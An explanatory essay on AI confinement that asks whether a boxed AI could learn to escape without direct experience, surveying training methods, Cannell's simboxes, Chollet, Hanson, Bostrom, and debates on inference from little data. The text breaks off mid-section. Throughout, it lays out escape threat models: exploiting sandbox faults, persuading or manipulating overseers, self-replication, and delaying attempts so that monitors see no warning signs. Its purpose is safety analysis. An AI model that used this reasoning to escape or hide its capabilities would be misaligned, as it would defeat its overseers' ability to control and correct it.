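# Can a confined AI acquire the skills of escape without direct experience of them?

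## What is a confined learner, and what counts as having no experience?

A confined learner is an AI system that its developers train and run with access to the outside world only through channels they choose. A simple example is a model on a computer with no internet connection, whose only output is text that a person reads on a screen. Confinement is most appealing early in a powerful system's life, when its developers know least about how it will behave.

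Some people argue that confinement at this stage is safe because the AI lacks the experience to escape, however secure the system holding it is. In their view, breaking out of a computer system takes skill, skill takes experience, and an AI that has always been confined has had no such experience. We call this claimed obstacle the bootstrapping barrier. Whether it exists depends on how AI systems acquire their abilities and on what "no experience" means.

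The usual definitions of confinement don't specify what counts as having no experience. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a risk analysis, uses "confinement" only for hardware or software measures inside the AI system that limit what it can do to the rest of the world. A metal box that blocks the system's radio emissions would qualify. "Containment" is the broader term, which also covers measures in the outside world, such as enforcement. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "sandboxing" for much the same idea: restricting a system's direct effect on the world, for instance by cutting its internet access.

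These definitions all concern what gets out of confinement, while the bootstrapping barrier depends on what gets in. A developer can train a model on a large part of the public web, move it to a machine with no network connection, and call it confined under any of these definitions. The model cannot act on the outside world, but it has already learned a lot about it from its training data.

### What escape would take

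To escape, a system would need the ability to get out, the inclination to try, and an opportunity. Bengio and colleagues list the same factors for loss of control in general, calling them capabilities, propensity and deployment environment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides opportunity into the setting in which people use the system, the resources it can reach, and the permissions it has. Experiments can also separate inclination from opportunity. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a trial in which AI agents overstepped their limits only when constraints were weakened and the agents also had a chance to act.

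Engineers normally understand confinement as removing a system's opportunity to escape. The bootstrapping barrier is the claim that confinement also prevents the system from learning how to escape. If that is true, developers have a second layer of protection, which would still hold if someone left a gap in the confinement. If it is false, the confinement may still be sound, but developers should assume that the system could use any gap it found.

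An escape-relevant capability is an ability that would help a system get out of confinement. *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds no consensus on which capabilities loss of control would require, what smaller abilities make them up, or how much of each would be enough. Existing lists often mix abilities with inclinations. For example, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examine eight properties. Persuasion and situational awareness (a system's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in) are abilities, while self-preservation is closer to an inclination. The researchers judged the evidence for most of the eight "weakly plausible", but they looked at models released up to mid-2025, so the ratings are weak evidence about current ones.

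Breaking escape into simpler component skills helps answer the question of ability. The first four skills in the table are general, and the rest are more specific.

| Component skill | How it would help an escape | Ordinary work that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Making whatever tools the attempt requires | Software development |
| Planning over many steps | Putting a long attempt in order | Research, large coding projects |
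| Modelling people | Predicting what overseers will notice or believe | Customer service, tutoring |
| Persistence | Carrying on after setbacks, keeping track of progress | Any task that lasts hours |
| Finding software faults | Locating a weakness in the confinement | Debugging, security review |
| Operating networks | Working across several machines | System administration |
| Persuasion | Getting a person to grant access | Sales, advice, teaching |

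Developers deliberately train most of the skills in the right-hand column, so we can't assume a model will lack them. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent, a model that uses tools to work through software tasks by itself, and holds that a strong one must combine an understanding of whole code repositories with tool use and long-horizon planning. Its developers trained separate specialists in software engineering, tool use and operating a computer by typed commands, among other fields, and then fused them into one model. The description of *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model (one whose trained weights anyone can download), advertises "long-horizon coding, knowledge work, and reasoning". Developers can also train persistence. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) presents a method for teaching agents to keep notes in files so that they can carry information through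 tasks too long for their working context. The practice tasks include shopping, coding and research.

Persuasion is less clear-cut, because a model can get better at it without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. Other items on their list, such as evading oversight, have no obvious use in a commercial product. But even these draw on ordinary skills. To replicate itself, a model would copy its own files to a new server and start a program there, using the same skills as routine server administration.

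So a defender of the barrier cannot rely much on the AI lacking components. The more promising argument is that combining the components into an escape takes experience that a confined AI cannot get.

### Three ways to lack experience

Direct experience, strictly speaking, means having practised a skill with feedback, by trying it, seeing what happens and adjusting. People also use the phrase more loosely to include having read about something. "Without direct experience" can therefore describe at least three very different learners, as the example of lock-picking shows.

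In a common door lock, a row of small pins on springs stops the cylinder from turning until every pin is at the right height. The correct key lifts them all into place at once. For someone who has read three books on picking such locks but has never held a pick, the skill is unpractised. She knows what to do but hasn't learned by feel how hard to press or what a pin does when it sets.

Someone else may never have heard that locks can be picked, but know a good deal about springs, pins and friction. If he saw a lock in cross-section, he might work out that a thin tool could do the key's job. The skill is undescribed for him, meaning that he has neither tried it nor read about it, though he has the component skills. His task is harder than hers because he has to invent the method before he can practise it.

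The last person has never seen a mechanism of any kind, so he lacks even the components of the skill. He would have to discover what a spring does before he could consider how to pick a lock.

It's easy to confuse these. The last person would probably fail, but we can infer almost nothing from that about the woman with the three books. Someone who says that a confined AI "has no experience" of hacking should say which person they have in mind, which requires knowing where a model's experience comes from.

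### How a model gets its skills

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. A model starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights, and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the process, because the team publishes its data and code along with its models. The team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers, then continued with about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens in a stage it calls mid-training. The model isn't told to learn grammar or programming at this point, but it learns both because they help with prediction.

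Loss is the number that training reduces, a measure of how badly the model predicts. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, with a minus sign added so that lower is better, it is

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here *u*ᵢ is the token that came next, the terms after the bar are the *k* tokens before it, and Θ is the weights. The true next token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the total. Because the loss sums over every kind of text, it is a poor guide to any single ability. During mid-training of one of its smaller models, the K2 Team saw scores on a general knowledge test fall by about 28 percentage points and recover by the next checkpoint,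 with no matching spike in the loss.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example demonstrates behaviour that developers want by pairing a question with a good answer, or a task with a record of someone completing it. van Duijn and colleagues say a typical run takes minutes to hours, but large developers take longer. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning of its largest model, which is still only about 2 percent of the amount used in pretraining.

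In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions, and training adjusts it toward those that score well. The score may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The K2 Team used automatic checks to train five specialist models in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining questions they could not answer. Depending on its field, a specialist might practise by running code in a sandbox, querying a search engine, or interacting with a program playing a user.

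Reinforcement learning is the training stage that supplies direct experience in the strict sense, and a developer can run it while the model stays confined. A sandbox needs no internet connection, and a simulated user is a program that can run inside it. A confined model can therefore still practice, though not on the real world.

Transfer is improvement at one task caused by training on another. Fine-tuning a pretrained model relies on it. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that fine-tuning is quick because the model reuses what it learned about language in pretraining. The transfer relevant to the bootstrapping barrier would be from permitted work, such as repairing software, to a skill useful for escape that nobody trained.

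Out-of-distribution generalization means performing correctly on kinds of inputs that were not in the training data. Models often fail at it, and sometimes they partly succeed. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent's ability to navigate the level had carried over, but the intended goal had not.

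In-context learning is learning a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports an argument that larger models are better at in-context learning, and that this explains some abilities that seem to appear suddenly. A confined learner that can do this could keep acquiring skills after training, from any documents its developers gave it.

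Elicitation is the prompting, tools or light training that brings out what a model can already do. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the test didn't elicit it, and the two failures can look identical. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, the note-keeping agents were already familiar with file operations from pretraining on code, and reinforcement learning turned that familiarity into a working long-term memory. After this training, the smaller of the two models, with about 4 billion weights, was competitive with a model of 35 billion on two standard tests of software and machine-learning work, so a test beforehand would have underestimated what it could do.

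### What a frontier model has already read

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their day, rarely publish their training data. Bengio and colleagues say only that the examples come "from across the internet". The K2 Team's open release gives a better idea of what that involves, with a web collection of 6.75 trillion tokens in 7.75 billion documents. The named sources include Wikipedia, arXiv, US patents, court records, the programmers' question site StackExchange, the technology forum Hacker News, and years of chat logs from people helping one another with the Ubuntu operating system. The training data also includes 259 million artificially generated programming tasks. A model trained on such data has been exposed many times to material on software faults, network administration and the psychology of persuasion, usually with explanations.

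Some newer material makes it harder to separate reading from practising. *No Second Run* (2026) describes producing records of AI agents at work for use in pretraining. Its developers turned 220,000 proposed changes to software projects into tasks that an agent could attempt, had smaller models attempt them, and kept 1.1 million of the resulting records, which averaged about 91,000 tokens each. Similar material from elsewhere brought the total to 134 billion tokens. The K2 Team generated 8.1 million tutoring dialogues in which one model attempts a mathematics problem and another asks questions that expose its mistakes.

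In lock-picking terms, this is closer to watching someone practise for hours, seeing every mistake and correction, than to reading the handbook or picking a lock yourself. The model has still practised nothing during this stage, but it has seen a great deal of practice, including the feedback.

A frontier model confined today would therefore rarely have to invent escape techniques from scratch, and would almost never lack the basic knowledge needed to invent them. For many skills relevant to escape, its developers could claim at most that it hasn't practised them, and they couldn't claim even that for programming or tool use. To make a model more ignorant, developers would have to deliberately remove whole subjects from its training data and decide how much ordinary usefulness they were willing to lose.

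## Why would lack of experience keep a confined learner in?

The bootstrapping barrier is easier to test as a list of separate claims. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Escape takes specific skills, such as finding a software fault or talking someone into granting access.
2. A learner can get those skills only by practising them or by knowing about the outside world.
3. Confinement withholds both the practice and the knowledge.
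4. Any escape skill that does grow in confinement grows gradually, so clumsy attempts come before competent ones.

The conclusion is that early confinement is safe.

If premises 1 to 3 are all true, the learner never becomes able to escape, however fast skills grow. Premise 4 is a fallback in case the learner gets some practice or knowledge anyway. To defeat the whole argument, a critic has to show both that the skill can develop in confinement and that it can do so without warning.

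The fallback, that slow growth in skill would produce clumsy attempts, holds only if the system tries to escape while it is still clumsy. A system that could judge its own chances might wait until it was more skilled, and its overseers would see no failed attempts, however gradually the skill had grown.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
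| 1. Escape takes specific skills | Whether frontier models became able hackers through general training or needed lessons in hacking |
| 2. Skills come only from practice or outside knowledge | How much a learner can infer from little data; whether skills carry over from unrelated training; whether a model that has read only text from before computers can learn to program |
| 3. Confinement withholds both | Whether removing a subject from the training data keeps the skill out; whether a model can learn a new skill from its prompt |
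| 4. Skill grows gradually | Grokking, a late and rapid move from memorizing training examples to solving unseen ones; abilities that seem to appear abruptly in larger models, and the dispute over whether the scoring creates the jump |

### A genius in a village

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, makes a detailed case for premises 2 and 3 in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). He proposes raising AI agents inside simulated worlds, or "simboxes", to find out which designs produce altruistic agents. The simplest simbox could be a text adventure with a language model as narrator. Later ones would resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would be realistic fantasy worlds with magic in place of technology. The agents would spend their whole lives there, and developers would keep modern knowledge out, so an agent would have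 no concept of a computer and no reason to suspect it was running on one.

Cannell thinks a moderately superhuman system could be hard to contain if it had read much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation, and he advises against trying. His argument therefore applies only to a learner whose developers have kept it ignorant from the start, which excludes today's frontier models.

Cannell argues that a trained agent's abilities depend mainly on the amount of computation used to train it, the data it learned from, and its architecture (the built-in design of the network). Simbox developers would look for a good architecture while keeping the data poor. Cannell holds that the training data limits what any agent with a realistic amount of computing power can do. He asks the reader to imagine Einstein or von Neumann raised in a village around 400 BCE. At best the child would become a Plato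 or a Pythagoras, and more likely a farmer. In either case, Cannell puts the containment risk "near epsilon", meaning almost zero. He notes that Plato came vaguely close to the idea that the world is a simulation, but was still billions of lifetimes away from being a serious risk.

This is convincing about one villager with one life, but Cannell suggests saving memory by running many copies of a mind that share most of what they learn. If 100 copies lived in 100 parallel worlds, he expects that they would learn almost 100 times faster than normal. He also wants the magic to be a hard intellectual puzzle that rewards agents with power for solving it, so that developers can measure their talent for invention. An agent that did well would have practised probing an unfamiliar system for rules it could use, which is part of finding software faults. It would still never have seen escape described,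 but it would have some of the component skills.

In a footnote, Cannell concedes that a superintelligence with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of the outside world from a single short lifetime of observations, by running enormous simulations internally. He guesses that this would take about as much computation as all of human civilization, which people would notice. Even then, manipulating humans might be the only way out of a well-designed simbox. He adds that such a system is not relevant to the human-level AI he expects first. But if enough computation can make up for missing data, ignorance only increases the computation needed to escape, and the safety of a simbox depends on the size of that increase.

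Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, mostly accepts that ignorance would help. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he calls withholding concepts such as computation a great idea for preventing escape, but he objects that it makes the test less reliable. An agent that has never heard of computers differs from one that will work in the real world, so the same training could produce a well-behaved agent in the simbox and a badly behaved one outside. Cannell answered that people born in 2000 differ similarly from people born in the year 0, with little effect on their alignment. He also suggested that developers could add analogues of technological concepts if necessary. But each analogue would give the agent another idea that premise 3 depends on withholding.

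### What a learner starts with and what it is given

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, made a broader version of the village argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence can't develop without a body, an environment and a culture. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. He also cited feral children, who in his account can no longer acquire language when they return to society.

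Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that human children have always grown up around other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could develop without them, but that this doesn't mean nobody could design one. This is a fair reply to the example of feral children, and it weakens the village analogy too, though it doesn't show that any actual AI can do better than the children did.

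Chollet's later paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is more useful for testing the barrier. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given its priors (what it starts with), its experience, and how far the task departs from what it trained on. Chollet separates intelligence from skill because a developer can also produce skill at a known task by building in the answers or supplying unlimited training data.

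To make this exact, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. *H*(*S*) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *S*, and *H*(*S* | *X*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *S* when it has *X* to work from. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, *L*₀ the learner before it trains on the task, and *L*ₜ the learner at step *t*, when it receives data *d*ₜ. Let *T* be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Priors *P*, experience *E* and generalization difficulty *G* are then

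$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid L_0)}{H(S)}$$

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[ H(S \mid L_t) - H(S \mid L_t, d_t) \right]$$

$$G = \frac{H(S \mid T, L_0)}{H(S)}$$

*P* is the share of the solution that the learner already has. *E* adds up the relevant information that is new to the learner at each step, so repetition and noise don't count. *G* is the share still missing when someone has both the original learner and the best program for the training examples. Each task that the learner masters contributes to its intelligence in proportion to

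$$\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{G}{P + E}$$

and Chollet averages this over tasks and over the courses of training that lead to success.

Suppose the shortest program for picking a certain lock is 1,000 bits long. One learner starts with 300 of those bits, gets 200 from training, and has to work out the other 500. Its *G*/(*P* + *E*) is 0.5/0.5, or 1. Another learner starts with 50 bits, gets 50 from training, and works out the remaining 900. Its ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. These numbers are only an illustration, since no general method exists for computing algorithmic complexity. Chollet's definition implies that a learner with few priors and little experience needs to be far more efficient to reach the same skill. The efficiency required rises steeply as priors and experience shrink, but the formula sets no point beyond which success is impossible.

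In this scheme, whatever a pretrained model has learned from text before it starts a new task is already part of *L*₀ and counts as a prior. A model trained on a wide range of writing about software therefore starts with a large *P* for finding software faults, even if it has never looked for one. Confining it afterwards can limit *E* but does not reduce *P*.

Chollet gave defenders of the barrier a stronger argument in 2019. He thought the evidence showed that deep learning models generalize only locally, like a lookup table that finds the most similar stored case. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than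 100. A system like that wouldn't learn to hack by training in some other field. But a game-playing system from 2019 is poor evidence about how well current models transfer skills between fields.

### Hanson on accumulated content

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks ability comes mostly from what a system has taken in. In 2011 he debated Yudkowsky on whether the first AI to improve itself rapidly could take over much of the world, and he summarized his position in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argued against a scenario in which an AI starts with almost no knowledge, discovers a powerful new way of thinking, and within a few weeks knows more than everyone else combined. Hanson expected superintelligence to exist eventually, but thought its abilities would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with better architecture adding little.

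Hanson's case rests partly on economic studies of innovation, which find that most value comes from many small improvements. He saw no reason why thinking would be different. He attributed human dominance over chimpanzees to culture, which let people accumulate insights. He also cited the AI researcher Doug Lenat. After building Eurisko, a program whose architecture Yudkowsky admired, Lenat concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of content, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Lenat then built CYC, a system with a great deal of content. Hanson admitted that CYC still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content or the wrong kind.

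Hanson's view supports inexperience as a barrier for a learner raised in a simbox, since a system without content should take a long time to become good at anything. The same view suggests that the barrier is weaker for a frontier model. If knowing more makes learning faster, a model that read trillions of tokens before its confinement is very well placed to learn the rest.

Developments in machine learning have since given Hanson some support. In the discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a 2023 look back at their debate about "foom" (slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities), one commenter credited Hanson with recognising the importance of human content. The commenter argued that, apart from game-playing AI, the systems then causing excitement relied heavily on imitating human experts. That judgement was about the models of 2023, and reinforcement learning has since given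 models far more practice of their own.

### Using one strength to get another

Premise 2 allows only two sources of skill, practice and outside knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a third in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a system uses its existing skills to build new ones. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives the example of an AI that uses its skill at AI research to give itself social skills. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economic productivity.

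Bostrom makes a related distinction elsewhere in the book, which the guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A system's direct reach is what it can do now. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do after building whatever it needs. He thinks minds that are superior in speed, in numbers working together, or in quality of thought differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. If he is right, a test showing that a confined system can't hack measures only its direct reach.

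The argument is weaker for a confined system, however, because many ways of using one strength to gain another require access to the outside world. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI could use social manipulation to get human researchers to improve it, or use hacking or economic productivity to get money. A confined system can't trade or break into outside machines, and the only people it can manipulate are its overseers. Its main remaining route is to improve its own intelligence, which would require spare computing power and some way to change its own weights or keep notes on what it had learned. Bostrom's superpowers are also relative to the abilities of other agents, so being a competent programmer wouldn't qualify.

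A confined system could still learn a good deal within these limits. Models already produce practice material for other models, such as the tutoring dialogues that the K2 Team generated for pretraining. Developers are likely to ask a confined system to help with AI research, and if they do, they will supply the computing power and the permission themselves.

Another participant doubted that general intelligence explains human success. Perhaps people succeeded just because they got better at storing and passing on information, much as Hanson argues. If so, reasoning alone might do little for an isolated learner. But that protects developers only if they have kept the information people have stored out of pretraining.

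### Impossible, or only slow?

Lack of experience could prevent a confined learner from acquiring the skills of escape (the strong claim), or it could only make acquiring them slow or very difficult (the weak claim). Chollet's 2017 essay often reads like the strong claim, but his formula supports the weak one. Cannell's footnote also implies the weak claim, although he thinks the difficulty is enormous. Hanson's argument was always about speed, so it fits the weak claim too.

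In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky agrees that any learner needs some experience to get from general ability to a specific skill, but he denies that this means it needs a lot. He imagines an AI that needs three days to learn to control an octopus's body, and asks why the delay should matter.

His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. An earlier version, AlphaGo, began with a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started without any human games, played against itself, and surpassed the best human players in three days. This refutes any version of the strong claim that covers all skills, but AlphaGo Zero still had a huge amount of practice. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, so the program could produce all the experience it needed without contact with the outside world. The example therefore counts against premise 3,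 that confinement withholds practice, but leaves open whether a learner could manage without any practice. Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that even a simple lookup method can master a game if it can generate unlimited data. As of 2019, he knew of no use for AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero outside board games.

How much a lack of experience hinders escape depends on the skill. The operating system inside a sandbox is real, so a learner that looks for faults in it gets real practice at hacking. Persuasion is harder to practise in confinement because a simulated person may not respond as a human overseer would. Lack of experience could therefore be a weak barrier to hacking and a fairly strong one to persuasion in the same system.

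The two claims also need different evidence. A single confined learner that acquires the relevant skill refutes the strong claim, however long it took. It doesn't refute the weak claim, which must be tested by measuring how much data, computation and time the skill takes to learn. A developer who relies on the weak claim needs an estimate of how long their system would take with the computing power it has. That estimate goes out of date whenever the system gets more computing power or new documents to read.

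## How much can be learned without acting?

A confined learner that can't practise and has read little might still work things out from the data it has. If enough intelligence can turn a little data into detailed knowledge of the outside world, premise 2 of the barrier fails, and keeping a learner ignorant achieves little. Whether it can is partly a mathematical question, so we can make progress on it before looking at experiments.

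Eliezer Yudkowsky set a very high limit on what can be learned by inference in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). The confined learner is the human race, in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, each brightening or dimming by the same factor. People treat every change as one bit. The changes stop after about a month and a half, and analysts arrange the resulting 4,194,304 bits as a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each.

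After years of work, two main theories remain. The grid may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid, after another decade, shows how the objects' motion changes and leads to a major revision. The fourth adds little. The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid beings whose computer is running our universe, and humanity eventually outwits them.

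Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam as an apple fell would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, after three video frames, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

### The dispute over the apple

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, disputed the claim in 2023. titotal grants that the earliest frames contain a lot of information. By comparing two of them, a learner might discover solid objects in three dimensions, and a third might reveal acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly. Once the learner has concluded that the apple accelerates steadily, the next twenty frames mostly repeat what it knows.

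The frames also give no sign that masses attract each other. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, Newton's law gives a pull of

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}$$

In ten seconds, the gravitational pull between two apples would move each one about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the point.) A light breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times as hard. On camera, two apples would fall side by side without drawing together, which looks like evidence against attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the pull between two balls centuries ago, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

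Many other theories fit the frames equally well. The ground might exert the same force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the learner has to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple lies out of view, with its centre thousands of kilometres away. Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, therefore favours the rival theories. The frames give even less reason to infer general relativity, because the observations that favoured it over Newton's theory came from astronomy, such as a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. titotal also reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity, so a learner that inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

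A commenter on titotal's post pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same fall for an apple, so the frames give no reason to prefer either. The preference then goes to the simpler theory, meaning the one with shorter equations, even if the other is easier to simulate. The commenter thought general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. titotal conceded that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew all the physics Einstein knew, but a learner with three frames knows none of it. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

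Another commenter objected that titotal had pictured the superintelligence as a clever physicist, and said a better model would be AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and Yudkowsky uses it as his theoretical limit. The commenter guessed that the laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte, while a few images hold megabytes. Someone else replied that the program must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more space than the laws. AIXI might therefore settle on the wrong laws if they made the rest shorter to describe.

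titotal has the better of the argument about the apple. But the learner in that argument knows no physics at all, and titotal adds that a real system would be nowhere near so deprived. When a commenter mentioned that astronomers detect distant planets from a slight, regular dimming of their stars, titotal answered that they can do so only because of the experiments people have done on Earth. A pretrained model is in the astronomers' position, since it starts with other people's physics and can get much further on a little data.

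### How many bits it takes

The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit, which on average rules out no more than half of the remaining possibilities. Picking one of *N* equally likely hypotheses therefore takes log₂ *N* bits, or about 30 bits for a billion hypotheses. The message in Yudkowsky's story has more than four million bits. If 99 percent of it were redundant, about 42,000 bits would remain. A commenter on titotal's post cites an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down. By that estimate, the remaining bits would be more than 80 times the number needed to single out those laws.

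However, a bit helps only if the hypotheses disagree about it. The evidence that some data provide for hypothesis *A* over hypothesis *B*, measured in bits, is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)}$$

If theory *A* makes an observation eight times as likely as theory *B* does, the learner gains 3 bits in favour of *A*. An apple falling at a steady acceleration is equally likely under the spaceship theory and the theory of gravity, so the ratio is 1 and the learner gains log₂ 1 = 0 bits, however many frames it watches. Yudkowsky accepts this limit too.

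The learner also needs to have the right hypothesis on its list and to compute what each one predicts. If it can check a million hypotheses per second, it would get through a billion (about 30 bits) in about 17 minutes. But 500 bits correspond to 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, hypotheses, which would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ seconds to check. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Going from 30 bits to 500 takes about 17 times as much data and about 10¹⁴¹ times as much checking.

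AIXI avoids this cost only because its computing power is unlimited, so it is a poor guide to what any machine can do. Cannell's concession that vast computing power could make up for missing data is a concession about the same search. Real learners shorten the search by building on ideas they already have. Einstein could put general relativity on his list partly because Bernhard Riemann had already invented the geometry it needs. (Researchers can test how far a model repeats such steps by training it only on old texts and asking it to rediscover later physics.)

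So a learner can learn a lot from a small amount of data if it has good ideas to choose between and the data distinguish them. But passive observation often can't distinguish at all between ideas about what would happen if the learner did something.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. "What does a symptom tell us about a disease?" is about seeing, "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?" is about doing, and "Was it the aspirin that cured me?" is about imagining what would have happened otherwise. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he argues that observation alone cannot answer questions about doing. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) pairs seeing with supervised and unsupervised learning, which includes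 learning to predict text. It pairs doing with methods that try several options to find out which works best. This seems to give defenders of the barrier a mathematical argument, since a model that has only read text has never acted.

A small example shows that the limit is real. Suppose 200 of 400 patients take a drug, and half of each group recovers. The drug looks useless. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes two mechanisms that would both produce these figures. Each depends on two hidden factors, which we can think of as coin tosses.

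In one world, the first coin decides whether a patient takes the drug, and the second decides whether they recover. The drug does nothing, so if a doctor gave it to all 400 patients, 200 would recover.

In the other world, patients take the drug only if their two coins match, and they recover if the first coin is heads. The drug would also cure anyone who tossed tails and then heads, but their coins don't match, so they never take it.

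| Coins in the other world | Takes the drug if left alone | Recovers if left alone | Recovers if the doctor gives everyone the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heads, tails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tails, heads | No | No | Yes |
| Tails, tails | Yes | No | No |

Each row describes about 100 patients. Someone who only watches sees the same four groups of 100 as before, but if the doctor gives everyone the drug, 300 recover. An observer could follow another million patients and still not know which world they were in, but a doctor who gave the drug to a few dozen people chosen at random would probably find out.

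Observation can also make a harmful action look helpful. In another invented case from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 percent of patients who take a drug survive, against 32 percent of those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, 25 percent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 percent would. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant people have.

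Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost any system, complete data about one layer leave some questions about higher layers open. Exceptions are so rare that a system picked at random has zero probability of being one. More computing power or more data of the same kind doesn't help, but an extra assumption about what affects what can. For example, someone who knew how the doctors chose their patients could sometimes correct for it and calculate the drug's effect from observations.

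### Learning from other people's experiments

The theorem limits what a learner can infer from watching a system run by itself, but much of what a language model reads is about people interfering with systems. A scientific paper reports what happened when someone changed something, and so does a programmer's account of tracking down a bug. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a learner who only reads the results of an experiment still has data about the effects of intervening.

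Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a learner trained only on records of other people's experiments could experiment for itself. They argue that it can in principle, if the records teach a procedure. Suppose an expert changes each variable in turn, notes the effects, and then uses what they learned to reach a goal. A learner that copies this procedure on an unfamiliar system will collect the information it needs. It doesn't have to know beforehand how the system works, but it has to interpret results it has never seen.

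To test this, the researchers built small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed in every episode. An expert program had five steps to intervene on each variable, then had to make one of them as large as possible. The learner, a neural network, trained by predicting the expert's actions and never acted itself during training. In all 1,277 causal structures used for training, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act in systems where D was the main route of influence on E, and asked it to make E large.

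The learner scored close to the maximum. It made the best possible choice more often than four simpler strategies did, such as repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version where only five of the ten variables mattered, it learned to experiment on just those that were relevant, including in combinations it had never seen the expert use.

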